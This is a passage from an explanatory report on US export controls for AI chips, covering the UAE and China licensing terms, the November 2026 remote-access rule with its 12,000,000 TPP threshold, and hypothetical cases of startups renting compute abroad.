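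If the startup instead buys 64 chips and puts them in a rack in Core42's building, Core42's approval does not cover them, because the startup receives and uses the chips itself. The supplier would need a license. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let such small buyers avoid licensing, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The UAE list therefore gives small companies a reason to rent from a few large operators instead of buying.

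The July rule gave Saudi Arabia no equivalent list, so chips for Humain still needed licenses. The remote-access rule of November 2026 added another license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

### The terms for selling chips to China

BIS published much more detailed conditions for China than for the Gulf. On January 15, 2026, it began case-by-case review of applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. Until then it had applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet these limits.

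The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. For each product, the total computing power sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what US customers have received. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

The remaining conditions resemble those of Data Center VEU and cover who uses the chips after they arrive. The buyer must describe how it checks its customers, and the exporter gives BIS that description and an account of the site's physical security. The exporter must also confirm that nobody on the Entity List and no military or military-intelligence user will get remote access.

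If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the buyer's intended remote customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. The requirement leaves out other D:5 countries, such as Libya and Somalia. For a data center in Shanghai, the list would still cover nearly every customer, but a Brazilian startup with no Chinese owner could rent there without being listed if it worked from outside the eight places.

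BIS also limited what tenants can do with what they train on the chips. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor any customer renting the chips will transfer the weights of a model trained on them to an end user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. The buyer and these customers also may not give a barred party direct or indirect remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

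Read literally, the first of these promises would bar a tenant from publishing its model. Several leading Chinese developers release their weights for anyone to download, and an applicant could not have named most of the people who download them. BIS did not discuss open models in the rule, so it is unclear whether it intended to prevent their release. In any case, an exporter in California could do little to stop a developer in Hangzhou from posting a file online. It can only get a promise from the data center, which must get one from the developer.

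The rule also treats Chinese companies better at home than abroad. BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a company in Shenzhen could get H200 chips for a data center in Shenzhen more easily than for one in Malaysia. BIS did not explain the difference. It may have wanted to keep Chinese companies from building capacity in third countries, where it would not count toward the 50% cap. The rule gave a Chinese company that wanted computing power in Malaysia more incentive to rent it from someone else.

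### How the conditions compare

The table sets the published terms of the three arrangements side by side.

| | Data Center VEU (October 2024) | UAE list (July 2026) | Chip licenses for China (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the approval | The operator, for named sites | The company or agency, throughout the UAE | The exporter, for the chips in its application |
| Customers reported to BIS | All current and potential customers | None | Remote customers tied to eight places |
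| When the operator reports again | Twice a year | No schedule | No schedule |
| Barred users | Set case by case in a private letter | Part 744 restrictions only | Entity List parties, military and weapons users |
| Limits on trained models | None | None | No transfer of weights to undisclosed users |
| Security of the site | Detailed plan, with inspections | No published standard | Description of physical security |
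| Expiry | None, but BIS can revoke it | April 2027 for G42 and Core42 | Depends on the license |

The published terms are not always stricter where the risk is higher. BIS reasonably asks for more about a data center in Shanghai than about one that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi, but an operator in Saudi Arabia applying for Data Center VEU in 2024 would have had to disclose more about its customers than a Chinese buyer did in 2026. For the Chinese buyer, BIS relied more on limiting the power and number of the chips, which it can check before they leave the United States.

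The arrangements also differ in how well they track changes in a data center's customers. A cloud company may gain and lose hundreds of tenants in a year. Under Data Center VEU, BIS would have received a new customer list every six months. The January 2026 certification covers the customers that the buyer intends to serve when the exporter applies, and it sets no date for updating the list. BIS can require reports in an individual license and says it will routinely check the certifications, but a tenant that signs up a year later may be known only to the data center.

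The China terms are also looser on individuals. One of BIS's examples for Data Center VEU was a ban on anyone working for a company on the Entity List, which would have covered a startup's part-time adviser who also worked for a listed company. The China terms bar the listed company itself from remote access. An adviser who works for a listed laboratory but logs in only for the startup would arguably comply with those terms, although the data center would have trouble telling whose work the adviser was doing.

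## What does the November 2026 remote-access rule require of operators and their customers?

Data Center VEU was optional. An operator that did not want to report its customers could buy chips under ordinary licenses, or without a license in countries where BIS did not require one. The remote-access rule, in force since November 19, 2026, applies to foreign data centers whether or not they have sought any authorization from BIS. Its main provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Most of these companies, referred to here as covered customers, are Chinese.

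### When a shipment needs a license

According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a license under § 744.24 when all of these are true:

- It is exporting or reexporting advanced chips, or transferring them within a foreign country.
- The chips will go into a data center that provides computing power to or for covered customers.
- That computing power exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this, in the EAR's broad sense, at the time of the transaction.

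The license is still for the hardware, but BIS made the remote customer a factor in determining what the hardware is for. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export, which would have overturned its 2009 opinion.

The preamble covers "direct or indirect" access, so if a Malaysian reseller rents 1,000 chips from an operator and passes them on to a company in Shenzhen, the operator still has to count them. The word "for" probably also covers work on a covered customer's behalf, such as a training run by a Dubai startup for a client in Beijing.

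BIS's May 2025 policy statement did not restrict ordinary commercial training, but § 744.24 applies to a Chinese company once its capacity passes the threshold, even if its purpose is harmless. The rule applies even if the company does no training, since BIS wrote that it was concerned about computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

The EAR normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US content. Suppliers who know of the restricted use cannot rely on that exemption, so an American chip is still covered after a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into a server.

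Data centers in the United States appear to fall outside § 744.24, because nobody exports the chips installed there. A company in Shanghai could apparently still rent 5,000 chips in Virginia, subject to the older restrictions on weapons and military work.

### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its H100, but that figure depends on sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros in the data. The EAR use the rate without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion. That rate already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to cross it.

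The same calculation with Nvidia's published speeds for other chips gives:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips that stay within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, and each rack totals 4.32 million TPP. Two racks are within the threshold, but three exceed it. Unless BIS raises the threshold, a data center will be able to rent fewer chips of each faster generation to covered customers without a license.

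TPP measures speed, so a threshold in TPP does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. An operator could rent out up to 757 H100s without exceeding it, whether for a week or for five years. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, 757 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled models. Covered customers would therefore have plenty of computing power for fine-tuning or for running a product of moderate size, but far too little at one site to train a leading model.

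### Whether tenants share the threshold

It is unclear whether the 12,000,000 TPP figure applies to each covered customer separately or to all covered customers at a site combined. BIS refers to supplying computing power to "companies" in the rule's summary, but to access for "an entity" in its description of § 744.24(a)(1). Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster uses the plural.

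The difference could affect whether a small tenant gets any chips. Suppose an operator in Ireland rents 500 H100s to a Chinese retailer and 200 to a Chinese carmaker, and a startup with a Chinese parent then asks for 60.

If BIS counts each tenant separately, the startup would use about 950,000 TPP, or 8% of its own allowance, and none of the three would come near the limit. If BIS adds them together, covered customers would be using 760 chips at the site, three over the limit. The operator could offer the startup 57 chips, apply for a license, or turn it away. Sixty chips bring in little money relative to the work of applying for a license, so the startup would have little bargaining power. Even if it got 57, the operator would have a reason to drop it as soon as the retailer wanted to expand.

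A shared count across companies seems more likely than a separate count for each. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to access at a data center or group of data centers, and separate counts would let an operator fill a very large site with twenty Chinese companies, each just under the limit. However, BIS's stated aim is to keep covered companies from training advanced models, which favors separate counts because what a company can train depends on its own chips. Until BIS clarifies this, a careful operator will probably use the site-wide total because it is stricter.

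A tenant's "access" is also hard to define when an operator assigns jobs to whichever machines are free. A customer that never uses more than 50 chips at once might run on several thousand different ones in a month. Counting peak use would give 50, but counting every machine the customer could reach would put many ordinary cloud services over the threshold.

### Sites that work as one

BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers." According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites that an operator has connected, digitally or otherwise, to work as one by pooling machines, spreading jobs across sites and keeping copies of the same data.

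An operator that rents 400 H100s to covered customers at each of two sites provides them with about 6.3 million TPP per site, or 12.7 million in total. It exceeds the threshold only if the sites are linked. Sites that just store each other's backups probably do not count as linked, because they do not share jobs.

The largest cloud companies face more risk because they have spent years making their data centers work as one system. If BIS treated such a network as a single linked facility, Chinese customers on three continents might have to share one allowance of 757 H100s. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. That would make the count easier but lose some of the efficiency of sharing machines.

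The definition depends on how facilities work together, so a customer could stay under the threshold by spreading its work among unrelated ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five operators with separate networks, for a total of 3,500 chips, without its rentals putting any operator over the threshold.

### When the customers change after delivery

If a data center starts providing significant computing power to covered customers after the chips are exported, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. This could apply to an operator that bought its chips to serve local hospitals and took on a Chinese client two years later.

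A change in end use counts as an in-country transfer even if the chips don't move, so signing a contract with a new customer can be a transfer. Morrison Foerster adds that the duty applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale, so it also covers an operator that bought its servers secondhand.

Operators therefore need to keep a running total. A site with 700 H100s in use by covered customers can accept 57 more. If a company in Hangzhou then buys an existing tenant with 100 chips, the total goes over the threshold even though no one has rented another chip. It is unclear how BIS would treat an operator that learned of such a takeover only afterwards.

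BIS gave operators 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they were already serving covered customers above the threshold. The wording requires them to have the license by then, so just applying may not be enough. The schedule is tight because part 750 of the EAR gives the agencies up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary license application, and pauses can extend that period.

An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions." This wording is milder than saying the operator will have broken the law. BIS may have chosen it because many of these operators received their chips lawfully, and refusing them more chips is the easiest way to put pressure on them. That would still be a severe penalty for a growing data center. A separate clause gives 30 days of relief to some shipments already in transit.

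### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS explained that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception matters commercially because Chinese-owned shopping and video apps need computing power near their many users outside China. But it is hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the operator may have to rely on the tenant's account of how the chips are being used.

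Mixed use raises another problem. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s in Finland for recommendations and 500 more for a chatbot. If the recommender chips don't count, the total is 7.9 million TPP and the operator needs no license. If any other use means the whole contract counts, the total is 87 million. The first approach fits BIS's reason for the exception better, but it requires the operator to make sure that the 5,000 chips are used only for recommendations.

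BIS introduces the exception with "However" immediately after the 90-day deadline, which suggests that operators already hosting recommender systems can continue without a license. Morrison Foerster, though, treats the relationship between the two provisions as needing discussion.

### Finding out who owns a customer

BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. That wording is broader than the license test, in which an operator decides whether a tenant counts toward the threshold by checking where the tenant and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

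If a Chinese venture fund holds 8% of a Singapore startup with Singaporean founders, the startup's chips would not count, because the fund is not its parent. But the operator would still be expected to find out about the stake and satisfy itself that the fund does not control the company in some other way, such as through a right to appoint directors or veto a sale. BIS's summary gives no minimum shareholding, so even a very small stake may be worth recording.

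Operators will find some customers harder to classify. A company in which two unrelated Chinese funds each own 30% may have no parent, even though Chinese investors hold a majority. If a company moved its registered office from Shenzhen to Singapore last year but kept its managers in Shenzhen, the operator has to decide what "headquartered" means. The preamble does not prescribe a questionnaire or a list of acceptable documents.

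Chip suppliers also have to ask, because they need a license if they know about the data center's customers. A server manufacturer will want the operator's assurance that it is under the threshold, which the operator can give only after questioning its tenants. A reseller between them has to relay the same questions and the answers. BIS also amended the recordkeeping rules in part 762 of the EAR, so operators should check how long they need to keep those answers.

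### Licenses for five more countries

Separately, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS said these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Secretary of Commerce can designate other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restored the older license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced with a worldwide requirement.

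Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the five-country requirement if the shipments are reported. Reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, and Morrison Foerster says the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must make them. The exclusion does not apply to § 744.24, so an American cloud company in Singapore still needs a license to serve covered customers above the threshold.

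For operators that are not themselves Chinese-owned, the two requirements combine like this:

| Operator and site | Covered customers at or under 12,000,000 TPP | Covered customers over 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Singapore | No license, but regular reports | License |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | License | License |
| Irish company in Ireland | No license | License |

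The Singaporean company needs a license even if all its tenants are local hospitals, while a nearby American competitor does not. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia because they can add machines without waiting for BIS, and they may be the only ones with capacity available to a local startup at short notice. A startup that wants to buy its own chips in Jakarta is also worse off than it would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which allowed small orders without a license. BIS mentions no minimum quantity in its summary of the new requirement.

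BIS intends to pressure governments too. It said it would monitor countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

### Compared with Data Center VEU

Data Center VEU was meant for a handful of operators, while § 744.24 could apply to every data center outside the United States that has advanced chips, including many whose owners have never dealt with BIS. In return for complying, a validated operator would have received shipments without individual licenses. Under § 744.24, an operator that checks all its customers and stays below the threshold gets only the assurance that it has not broken the rule.

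The duties are narrower than a validated operator's, though. BIS wanted a validated operator to describe its guards, network, suppliers and staff, and to report all its customers twice a year. Section 744.24 covers one group of customers, and the preamble describes no routine report for an operator under the threshold. BIS may therefore learn less about an ordinary tenant than it would have from a validated operator, even though the operator has to ask more questions.

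The threshold is also public, so a tenant and its operator can both calculate whether it has been reached, at least once they know how BIS counts. Under Data Center VEU, BIS could have set a limit for "entities of concern" in a confidential letter, and a tenant might never have learned the number.

Validated status would probably not have excused an operator from the new control, because BIS placed the control in part 744, and a validated operator could not use its chips for activities described in that part. The same applies to the UAE list of July 2026, since BIS stated then that being on the list did not override part 744. Microsoft or G42 probably needs a license to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP in Abu Dhabi to covered customers, despite its approval.

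BIS says it will review license applications under § 744.24 case by case. That is more lenient than the policy it published in the Federal Register in January 2026, which kept a presumption of denial for covered companies that want to buy H200-class chips outside China. So a Chinese company in Dublin would have a better chance of renting 1,000 of those chips from an Irish operator than of buying them. BIS has not said what would persuade it to approve a rental.

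### The dispute over earlier rentals

Before November 2026, some operators relied on the 2009 opinion to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Morrison Foerster believes BIS's current position on the legality of those arrangements is open to challenge.

The disagreement is probably over what "for" means. BIS's 2023 headquarters test covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. If an Indonesian company with no Chinese owners had bought 5,000 chips in 2025 for a data center it had designed around a single Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant from the start. The company could answer that BIS's example was a Chinese cloud provider abroad, which would hold the chips itself, and that BIS had told the industry in 2009 that customers of a computing service receive no export.

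Both sides in a dispute over conduct before the new rule could cite BIS's wording. BIS calls § 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls," which implies that the existing controls did not cover ordinary rentals. BIS also says it is establishing "new restrictions," and an operator accused of an earlier violation would quote both phrases.

Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) on May 31 stated that bona fide data center operators did not have to stop ongoing use if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) repeats this condition. But applying it requires an answer to the disputed question. A license obtained by February 2027 would allow an operator to continue, but it would not necessarily protect the operator from a penalty for earlier conduct.

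### Comments, and a bill in Congress

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS can still change it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies' comments address the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity. A tenant can mark business information in its comment as confidential if it also files a public version.

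The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that this was unprecedented in their experience. BIS's licensing officers will now have to interpret wording that other people wrote, so it may be harder than usual to find out what the drafters meant.

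In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called the rule an important step. The House had already passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself, alongside exports, reexports and transfers, and issue licenses and penalties for it. Its main condition, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), is that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

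With that power, BIS would no longer have to regulate tenants through the supply of hardware. It could require a company to get a license to log in, even if nobody had shipped or transferred a chip, and it could probably cover data centers in the United States. It could also restrict remote use of other controlled items, including the kind of hosted software it did not regulate in its 2014 opinion.

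Opponents of § 744.24 could cite the bill, arguing that Congress would not be considering a new power over remote access if BIS already had one. BIS could reply that it is controlling the end use of exported chips, which the 2018 statute already allows. That is a good answer for new shipments, but it is less convincing when an operator has had its chips for years and has only signed up another customer.

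The bill has moved more slowly in the Senate. Latham & Watkins (2026) reported that it had gone to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging passage of the bill and its Senate version, S. 3519 (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Unless they become law first, both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be receptive, since Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes growing support in both parties for tighter controls on chips.

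## What must a startup renting compute abroad prove, and what can it lose?

A startup usually encounters these rules when its operator asks it questions. What it must prove depends on who owns it, where it rents and how many chips it wants. In each of the three hypothetical cases below, the operator has local owners and no other covered customers.

| Case | Startup | Site | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Counts toward the 12,000,000 threshold? |
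|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | German, no Chinese ties | Malaysia | 1,024 | 16.2 million | No |
| 2 | Singaporean, with a parent headquartered in China | Singapore | 600, then 900 | 9.5 million, then 14.2 million | Yes |
| 3 | Indonesian, with a Chinese fund holding 15% and an engineer in Hong Kong | Malaysia | 256 | 4.1 million | Probably not |

Each case starts with the law now in force and then supposes that the operator holds a Data Center VEU letter. That part is hypothetical, since neither Malaysia nor Singapore was eligible in 2024 and it is unsettled whether anyone can still apply. The imaginary letter uses conditions that BIS gave as examples in the Federal Register:

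- Nobody who works for a company or country of concern, or for a party on the Entity List, may log in.
- No company of concern may use more than 8 million TPP, or 505 H100s. BIS never published a figure, so this one is made up.
- US officials may inspect the site.

A "company of concern" here means a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The operator also sends BIS the usual half-yearly report on its customers.

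### Case 1: a German startup in Malaysia

A Munich company founded in 2024 wants to rent 1,024 H100s for twelve weeks to train a model. The chips total 16.2 million TPP, which is over the public threshold, but only capacity for covered customers counts toward it. Once the operator is satisfied that the startup is not a covered customer, § 744.24 does not limit how much compute the startup can rent.

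The operator will ask where the startup and any parent have their headquarters, who owns the startup, what it will train and whether it is working for someone else. A German limited company files a list of shareholders with the commercial register, so it can prove its direct ownership quickly. If one shareholder is a venture fund, the list does not show who invested in the fund, and the startup may need a letter from the fund's manager.

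A startup's age may cause it more trouble than its ownership. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists BIS's warning signs for chip suppliers, which include recipients with no apparent need for so many chips and buyers with no history of purchasing advanced chips before October 2022. Any company founded after that date lacks this history. BIS also tells suppliers to check when a company was incorporated, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released industry guidance on preventing diversion*. BIS wrote these checks for sales, but a cautious operator may apply them to rentals.

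At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips for twelve weeks would cost about $4.1 million. An operator might reasonably ask how a company with fifteen employees will pay that. The startup can answer with evidence of its funding and a technical plan that explains why it needs that many chips.

The size of the data center can also prompt questions. BIS suggested that suppliers look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run roughly 7,800 chips. The German startup needs only 1.3 megawatts, but if it rents in one of these larger data centers, the operator may pass on its supplier's questions.

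#### What remains doubtful

Even if the startup answers everything correctly, it can still have to wait if the operator has yet to buy its chips. The supplier now needs a license to send them to Malaysia, and the agencies can take up to 90 days to decide. Chips the operator imported before November 19, 2026, needed no license.

That license may also carry conditions that affect the startup. For certain chip exports to China, BIS added to the customer screening described in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) and also required the receiving site to "manage and limit" the computing capacity it rents out, for both training and inference. BIS may require less of a Malaysian operator, but a tenant cannot assume that a license for the hardware won't restrict the tenant's own work.

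The license requirement for Malaysia also covers transfers within the country, and a change of end user can be a transfer. Read very broadly, the requirement could make an operator get a license each time it signs a customer, even a German one. BIS probably did not intend this, because it would apply a rule about diverted hardware to ordinary rentals and leave the agency's 2009 opinion with almost no effect in Malaysia.

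The startup's clients matter too, because training a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen could count as providing computing power "for" a covered customer. If the startup uses 128 of its chips for that contract, BIS could count either those chips' 2 million TPP or the whole rental's 16.2 million. Keeping the client's work on separate machines would make the lower figure easier to defend.

#### If a Chinese company buys the startup

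If the carmaker buys the whole company in week six, all 1,024 chips will serve a covered customer, and the operator will be 267 chips over the threshold. The 90-day period in the remote-access rule does not help, because it covers only services that were above the threshold before the rule was published.

The operator could reduce the startup to 757 chips while it applies for a license. If the run slows in proportion, the remaining six weeks of work would take about eight weeks. An operator that learned of the sale late could also consider reporting itself. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS directs companies to § 764.5 of the EAR, which covers voluntary self-disclosures.

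#### Under the Data Center VEU letter

The startup would have to disclose more, because the operator would identify it to BIS, describe its work, and need to know whether any of its engineers also work for a party on the Entity List. In return, the operator could receive more chips without waiting for a license for each shipment. That could be a good trade for a startup with simple ownership and no sensitive information to protect.

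After a Chinese takeover, the letter would be stricter than the public rule and would limit the startup to at most 505 chips. Read literally, the ban on people who work for a company of concern would keep out the startup's entire staff.

### Case 2: a Chinese-owned company in Singapore

This company rents 600 H100s and wants 900. It can easily show that its owner is a company in China. It must document how it uses the chips and how many it needs, because the operator can give it only 157 more without a license.

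If the operator already has the 300 extra chips sitting idle, it needs a license to put them to this new use. If it has to buy them, the supplier needs a license for Singapore in any case, and § 744.24 also applies because the supplier will know about the tenant.

Buying the 300 chips specially creates another risk. If BIS decides that they are really "for" the tenant, its January 2026 presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad could apply alongside the case-by-case review under § 744.24. BIS wrote in January that the new policy governs when an application meets the criteria of more than one licensing policy, but it is doubtful that this settles a conflict with a rule that took effect ten months later.

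#### Whether a license is worth waiting for

Suppose the company planned a 60-day training run on 900 chips, and the run speeds up or slows down in proportion to their number. These are its options:

| Choice | Finished after |
|---|---|
| Start now on 600 chips | 90 days |
| Start now on 757 chips | About 71 days |
| Wait 90 days for a license, then use 900 | 150 days |

Even on 600 chips, the run would end on the day the ordinary 90-day limit expires, so the company would do better to start immediately on 757 chips. A license makes sense if the company needs 900 chips for years, for example to serve a growing number of users.

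The company could rent the other 300 from an unconnected operator, but training one model across two sites is much harder than running separate experiments at each. It could apparently also rent all 900 in the United States, where § 744.24 does not seem to apply.

#### If the use changes

Using some chips for a recommender system can change how many count toward the license requirement. Suppose the company rents 900 chips and tells the operator that 300 of them run the recommender for a shopping app. If BIS exempts those chips separately, only 600 count, and the company needs no license. Then, three weeks into a training run on the 600, the company's engineers add the other 300 to speed it up.

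The total rises from 9.5 million to 14.2 million TPP, although nobody has rented another chip. The operator now has to withdraw at least 143 chips from the run or get a license, and the tenant has made its earlier statement false. It would have been safer to keep the two groups of machines under separate accounts and require a manager's approval to combine them.

Training AI models for Chinese clients can in some cases put a foreign company on the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A listing would affect the company's purchases of all kinds of US technology, not just its compute rental. A Chinese-owned startup therefore has reason to keep records of who commissioned its models and what they are for.

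#### Under the Data Center VEU letter

The company's existing 600 chips would exceed the letter's limit by 95. The ban on staff would be a bigger problem, because everyone at the company works for a company of concern. An operator with such a letter could ask BIS how the limit and the total ban fit together, but would probably refuse the customer in the meantime.

### Case 3: a Chinese investor and an engineer in Hong Kong

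An Indonesian startup rents 256 H100s in Malaysia. A Chinese venture fund owns 15% of the startup, and one of its engineers lives in Hong Kong. The startup has its headquarters in Jakarta and has no parent company, so the chips it rents probably do not count toward the threshold. It may still have to explain more than either of the other two companies.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners across their customer base, meaning the people or companies that finally own or control each customer. An operator doing the same would ask for:

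- the startup's capitalization table, which lists every shareholder and its percentage
- the agreement with the Chinese fund, including any board seat, veto or option to buy more shares
- any convertible loans, which can later turn into shares
- the place where the directors meet and the managers work

Indirect ownership is harder to document. If a Singapore fund owns 20% of the startup, and a Chinese insurer supplied 10% of that fund's money, the insurer has a 2% indirect interest in the startup. BIS expects operators to look for indirect ownership, but funds often keep their investors' names confidential, and a small startup has little power to make funds disclose them. The startup may get only a letter stating that no Chinese investor controls the fund, and the operator has to decide whether to accept it.

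The engineer does not make the startup Chinese under the headquarters test, which applies to companies, not their employees. But US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a login from there may alarm an operator's compliance staff.

The engineer's downloads can also matter. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's older position on hosted software as assuming that foreign users could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology. An engineer who works entirely on the remote machine fits that description better than one who copies controlled technical files to a laptop in Hong Kong. Copying those files could be an export to China that needs its own license. The startup should therefore be able to show the engineer's permissions and download history.

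Limiting what anyone can download from outside the office is better than removing the engineer from the project. Removing the engineer only because of nationality or birthplace might break employment law, and § 744.24 would not require it.

#### If the investor takes control

During the training run, the startup runs short of money and the Chinese fund raises its stake to 60%. If the fund is now the ultimate parent, all 256 chips count. The operator has no other covered customers, so it records the change and the run continues.

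The same investment could stop the run at another site. If covered customers there were already using more than 501 chips, and if BIS adds customers together, the startup's 256 would put the operator over the threshold. A founder negotiating with the fund would need to know how far below the threshold the operator is, but the operator may refuse to say because the answer would reveal other customers' business.

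#### Under the Data Center VEU letter

The 15% stake alone would not make the letter's limit apply to the startup. The engineer could also log in, as long as the engineer worked only for the startup. A part-time teaching job at a public university in Hong Kong might change that, since the engineer would arguably be working for a country of concern.

If the fund took 60%, the startup would still be well below 8 million TPP, but the ban on staff would apply to everyone. The letter would require a run to stop even if the public rule allowed it to continue.

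### What it costs when a run stops

A startup that loses access to rented compute can still keep its model if it has stored a copy elsewhere. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything they need to resume. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a common training method needs about 14 bytes per parameter, so each checkpoint takes up roughly one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second can copy it to another country in a little over two hours.

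Suppose the German startup saves a checkpoint every two hours and always has a recent copy elsewhere. If the operator suddenly cuts it off, the startup may lose a few hours of work, worth about $2,000 an hour at the assumed price. If the only copies are on the operator's disks and the operator locks the account after six weeks, the startup loses about $2.1 million of computing time.

Export controls no longer complicate storing a copy of an advanced closed model's weights abroad. But the startup still has to find another 1,024 connected chips before it can continue, and that may take much longer than moving the data.

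### If the operator loses its approval

It is unclear what would happen to machines already running if BIS suspended an operator's Data Center VEU authorization. In May 2026, BIS let bona fide operators keep using chips they already had, but only "until further notice." This suggests BIS prefers to avoid sudden shutdowns but does not promise tenants that it always will.

A startup that has paid for chips not yet delivered is in a worse position. If the German company puts down a 25% deposit, just over $1 million, for servers due in March, and BIS suspends the operator's approval in February, the servers may never arrive. Whether the startup gets its money back depends on the contract and on whether the operator still has the cash.

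Ordinary licenses do not remove this risk. Under the remote-access rule, an operator that serves too many covered customers without permission can face restrictions on future chip supplies. Its other tenants, including startups that had no part in that decision, might keep their current machines, but the operator could be unable to add more or replace those that fail.

### Why operators may refuse small customers

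An operator loses little by turning down a doubtful startup. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, earns the same profit on each, and fears that one bad customer could cost it a year's profit from the whole site. It gains from accepting a tenant only if

chance of losing the business < tenant's chips ÷ operator's chips.

The limit is 2.56% for the Indonesian startup with 256 chips, 0.08% for a tenant with eight chips, and 25% for one with 2,500. This simple model leaves out the possibility that a larger tenant would also do more damage, but it shows why an operator may accept a large customer with an awkward shareholder and reject a small customer with the same shareholder.

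The cost of checking a tenant has a similar effect. At $2 per chip-hour and a 20% profit margin, a tenant renting eight chips earns the operator about $2,300 a month. A $3,000 legal review of a complicated ownership structure would more than wipe out the first month's profit. A tenant renting 1,024 chips would earn the operator nearly $300,000 a month, which easily covers the review.

Small companies can also look evasive when they are hiding nothing, because a founder waiting for a fund's lawyers to reply may sound vague about ownership for weeks. Having the ownership documents ready before asking for a price would help, especially if the startup approaches several operators at once.

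Disclosure is also a risk, because the startup may have to describe its model, investors and clients in detail to an operator that develops competing models. Confidentiality terms can limit how the operator uses this information, but its staff will still have seen it. A large customer can ask for a separate compliance team or an outside lawyer to handle its documents, but a company renting eight chips usually cannot.

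### Where else a startup can go

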